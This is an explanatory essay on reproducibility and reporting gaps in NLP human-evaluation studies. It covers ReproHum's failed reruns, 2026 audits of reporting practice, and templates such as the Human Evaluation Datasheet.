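Only an attempt to rerun an evaluation can show whether the details missing from a paper matter. ReproHum, a project led from Dublin City University and the University of Aberdeen, set out to do this with about 20 partner laboratories. It planned to have several teams repeat each evaluation and to vary the conditions in later rounds, for example by replacing a seven-point scale with a five-point one. CiTIUS, one of the partners, refers to more than 50 coordinated repeats on its *ReproHum* page.

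Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, explain why that plan failed. They searched for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" in papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading outlets, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its journal, and found 177 papers. They removed 61, mostly because the papers reported no new human evaluation, and a few because repeating the evaluation would have cost over $2,000 or needed specialists such as doctors.

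Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers had enough public information for someone to repeat the study. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater in 37. Belz and colleagues wrote to each paper's authors and sent reminders. They heard back about 45 papers and got enough information to continue with 20 of them. Most of the other authors who replied couldn't send the rated outputs or the rating screen, often because they had been graduate students at the time and nobody had kept the files. After several more rounds of questions, the project had every detail it needed for 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

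That figure is low largely because some authors did not reply. Of those who did, 44% could help, and some of the non-responders might also have been able to.

Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat, and found flaws in five of them once they had the files. The flaws included reporting mistakes, errors in scripts, and researchers stepping in by hand while an experiment was running. Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would have reproduced the flaw, and correcting it would have meant running a different experiment. The project therefore now standardizes and corrects an evaluation, has two teams run the corrected version, and compares their results with each other instead of with the original.

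A second paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), checked the 5% figure on 20 papers drawn at random from a larger pool. Only one (5%) had published both the outputs and the rating screen, though a sample this small is compatible with a true share of up to about 25%.

### What the repeats found

The same paper collects the results of six earlier repeats, which researchers carried out for shared tasks on reproducibility. It measures the difference between the original and repeated scores with a coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation as a percentage of their average, adjusted for the small number of scores. Identical scores give 0. A system that scored 3.0 in the original and 3.6 in the repeat would have a coefficient of about 13 before the adjustment.

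| What raters judged | Scale | Raters (original / repeat) | Coefficient of variation | Same order of systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | −2 to 2 | 3 / 3 | 9.0 | No |
| Stance, clarity and fluency | Two categories for stance, 1–7 for the rest | 20 / 20 | 11.9 | Not applicable |
| Four qualities, such as coverage and grammar | 1–5 | 19 / 19 | 22.2 | No |
| Grammar and meaning | 1–5 / 1–10 | 3 / 5 | 25.6 | No |
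| Errors marked in the text | 2 or 3 labels | 7 / 7 | 29.2 | On two of four measures |
| Strength of preference | −3 to 3 | 25 / 11 | 72.3 | No |

Sorting outputs into two stances was the simplest judgment and the most reproducible, with a figure of 6.1. In the last two rows, an original author took part in the repeat, but the scores still differed more than in any other row. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain those differences, although the final repeat also had fewer than half as many raters. The two studies in the fourth row used different scales, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about either one.

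Belz and colleagues conclude that the repeated scores correlated positively with the original ones, but mostly not strongly. They list positive correlations for 10 of 13 measures. The other three had a correlation of −1, a complete reversal, probably because those comparisons involved only two systems.

Reproducing an identical ranking is also a demanding test. If a study ranks five systems, and each neighboring pair has an 80% chance of keeping its order in a repeat, the whole ranking will be the same only about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power, treating the pairs as independent). Some of the "no" entries may come from two close systems swapping places. The size of the score differences is harder to explain this way.

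In one of ReproHum's own repeat studies, *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser had raters compare the fluency of text from a language model with that of text from other systems, and could not reproduce the original results. Their raters more often preferred one response instead of calling a tie. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of raters or to individual answers, so they could not tell whether the difference came from the raters, the instructions or chance. The original team's raw ratings would have shown at least whether a few raters had produced most of the ties.

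### Has reporting improved?

Two audits from June 2026 cover the years in which large language models became dominant in the field. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, started from 9,172 papers at the main ACL conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword and language-model filters left 1,891 that seemed to study longer generated texts and use human evaluation. Five people then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 and coded the 284 papers that did both. They recorded which of 20 details each paper reported, giving credit for any information, however thin.

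The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, though Mei and colleagues would expect about 15 or 16 from most studies. Nearly all papers named the qualities they evaluated (98%), and most gave the number of items (85%) and raters (77%). About half described their guidelines or justified their choice of qualities. Only 29% mentioned pay, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals or tests. None had calculated in advance how many judgments the study needed. The typical evaluation had three raters and 170 items, and these sizes seem to follow custom, since hardly any papers justified them.

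Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked further back in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, which covers 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They extracted the details of each task with a language model, which they had checked against 72 tasks coded by people. Each task's score is the share of relevant details that the paper reports. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. It stepped up slightly in 2022, when the ACL conferences adopted a checklist for authors covering data, raters and ethics, and then kept rising, but more slowly than before.

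The slowdown is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The earlier trend rests on only four years of data, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that a similar checklist at another conference may have changed habits in 2021. Growth in model evaluations, which authors describe less fully than new datasets, doesn't explain the slowdown, because reporting leveled off for both at about the same time.

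Reporting has probably improved since 2018, though not by much recently. The share of papers with no clear number of raters was 51% in the ReproHum set and 23% in the later audit by Mei and colleagues. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ReproHum needed a number precise enough to rerun the study, while Mei and colleagues accepted any number.

Meanwhile, human evaluation has become less common. Based on counts from Mei and colleagues, it appeared in about 61% of papers on longer texts in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Half of the papers they read closely used model judges, and a fifth of those used them for qualities that no person had rated. Mei and colleagues also say that researchers increasingly use human ratings to check model judges, but their figures for one conference rose from 4% of papers in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. They saw no obvious improvement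 in reporting in papers that did this, even though undocumented human ratings are a poor standard for checking a model judge.

### What counting details can't show

A task may be well designed even if the paper leaves out details about it. A team may have interviewed 24 people about the tenant's question, rewritten it twice and then cut the paragraph describing this work to meet a page limit, in which case an auditor would record no test. Kunilovskaya and colleagues make the same point about their own data, and treat gaps as a lack of transparency, not as proof that researchers skipped a step.

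A study can report its raters, pay and agreement in full and still use a double-barreled question. The faults in five of the six ReproHum experiments emerged only after Belz and colleagues had the files, so an audit of the papers alone would have missed many of them.

Audits are also rating tasks and have the same weaknesses. Mei and colleagues' coders agreed on 81% of yes/no questions (kappa 0.51), but this was measured on only five papers. Two people coding the same task for Kunilovskaya and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.585. Agreement was lowest on questions such as whether guidelines were available, partly because the papers themselves were ambiguous.

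Definitions also make a large difference. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers reported how they recruited raters for 90% of tasks, while Mei and colleagues found that 65% of papers gave no information about the recruitment platform. Both can be true because "we asked graduate students" describes the recruitment without naming a platform. The two audits used nearly the same definition for reporting the number of items rated, and their figures were 86% and 85%.

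All these figures describe research papers, mostly from one family of conferences. The feedback datasets that companies use for training fall largely outside them.

### What another team needs

The table lists what a report on the tenant task should contain. Figures out of 20 or 26 come from the random sample of 20 papers, covering 26 experiments, that Belz and colleagues checked. The training figure is from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, and the other percentages are from Mei and colleagues.

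| Detail | Example | How often auditors found it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and definition | "How helpful is this answer?", with the definition the raters saw | Definitions clear in 5 of 26 experiments |
| Scale | Five labeled points, stored as 0–4, with a separate "I can't judge this" | Not counted |
| Image of the screen, and the outputs rated | A screenshot and a file of all 200 answers | Both in 1 of 20 papers |
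| Instructions and training | The full guide and the practice answers | Instructions clear in 3 of 26 experiments; training in 19% of tasks |
| Allocation and order | Three raters per answer, 30 answers each, a new random order for every rater | Raters per item clear in 19 of 26 experiments |
| Raters and pay | Twenty tenants from an online panel, fluent in English, £12 an hour | Number of raters in 77% of papers; pay in 29% |
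| Tests before collection | Interviews and a pilot, and what changed after each | Any quality procedure, including pilots, in 22% of papers |
| Exclusions | The rule, when the team set it, and results with and without the excluded raters | Filtering in 6% of papers |
| Agreement | The ICC for absolute agreement, before and after exclusions | 46% of papers |
| Raw ratings | One row per judgment, with rater code, answer, score, time and position in the order | Not counted |

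Raw ratings are the most useful item on the list because they let others redo the analysis. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could estimate how strict OpenAI's raters were because they had the individual scores, and someone who distrusts averages can fit an ordinal model to the same data. Kiritchenko and Mohammad released every judgment from their comparison of rating scales and best-worst scaling, along with their scripts and the instructions for both methods, so anyone can check the reliability figures or try a different way of scoring the terms.

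Publishing ratings can compromise the raters' privacy. Age, nationality and politics may affect how people judge whether an answer is offensive, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on such topics to report these traits. They also warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need. For the tenant's question, whether a rater has rented a home is probably more relevant than her politics, and is safer to release.

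Templates exist for most of this. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), by Shimorina and Belz, is an online form for a single experiment, meaning one set of comparable systems and one design, though raters may judge several qualities. Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. The datasheet deals with the confusion over names by classifying each quality in three ways, whatever the researchers call it:

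| Question to raters | Type of judgment | About form or content | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the deadline correct?" | Correctness | Content | An outside source, the law |
| "How helpful is this answer?" | Goodness | Content | The input, the tenant's question |
| "Is the grammar correct?" | Correctness | Form | Nothing, the text stands alone |

Two studies that both say "quality" but differ in these columns have measured different things, and a reader can see it at once.

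Researchers can complete most of the datasheet before they collect any data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of the datasheet's questions to answer in advance, including what raters will see, how the researchers will process the answers and how large a difference the sample can detect. A dated copy also shows whether the researchers chose an exclusion rule before seeing the results. Completing the datasheet early also helps designers find gaps, such as not having decided what raters will see, before they hire anyone.

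Mei and colleagues think the essentials fit in one paragraph, with the guidelines and screenshots in an appendix, and they offer a paragraph about their own audit as a minimum template. That paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes/no questions, but their methods section gives 81%, and the figures for multiple-choice questions don't match either. Raw data would expose errors of this kind.

A report needs different entries when the judge is a model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how much of the text the model saw, the settings that control randomness, and how the researchers validated the output. The prompt should appear word for word, including the range of numbers and whether the judge could use decimals, because researchers found that changing either one changed the scores.
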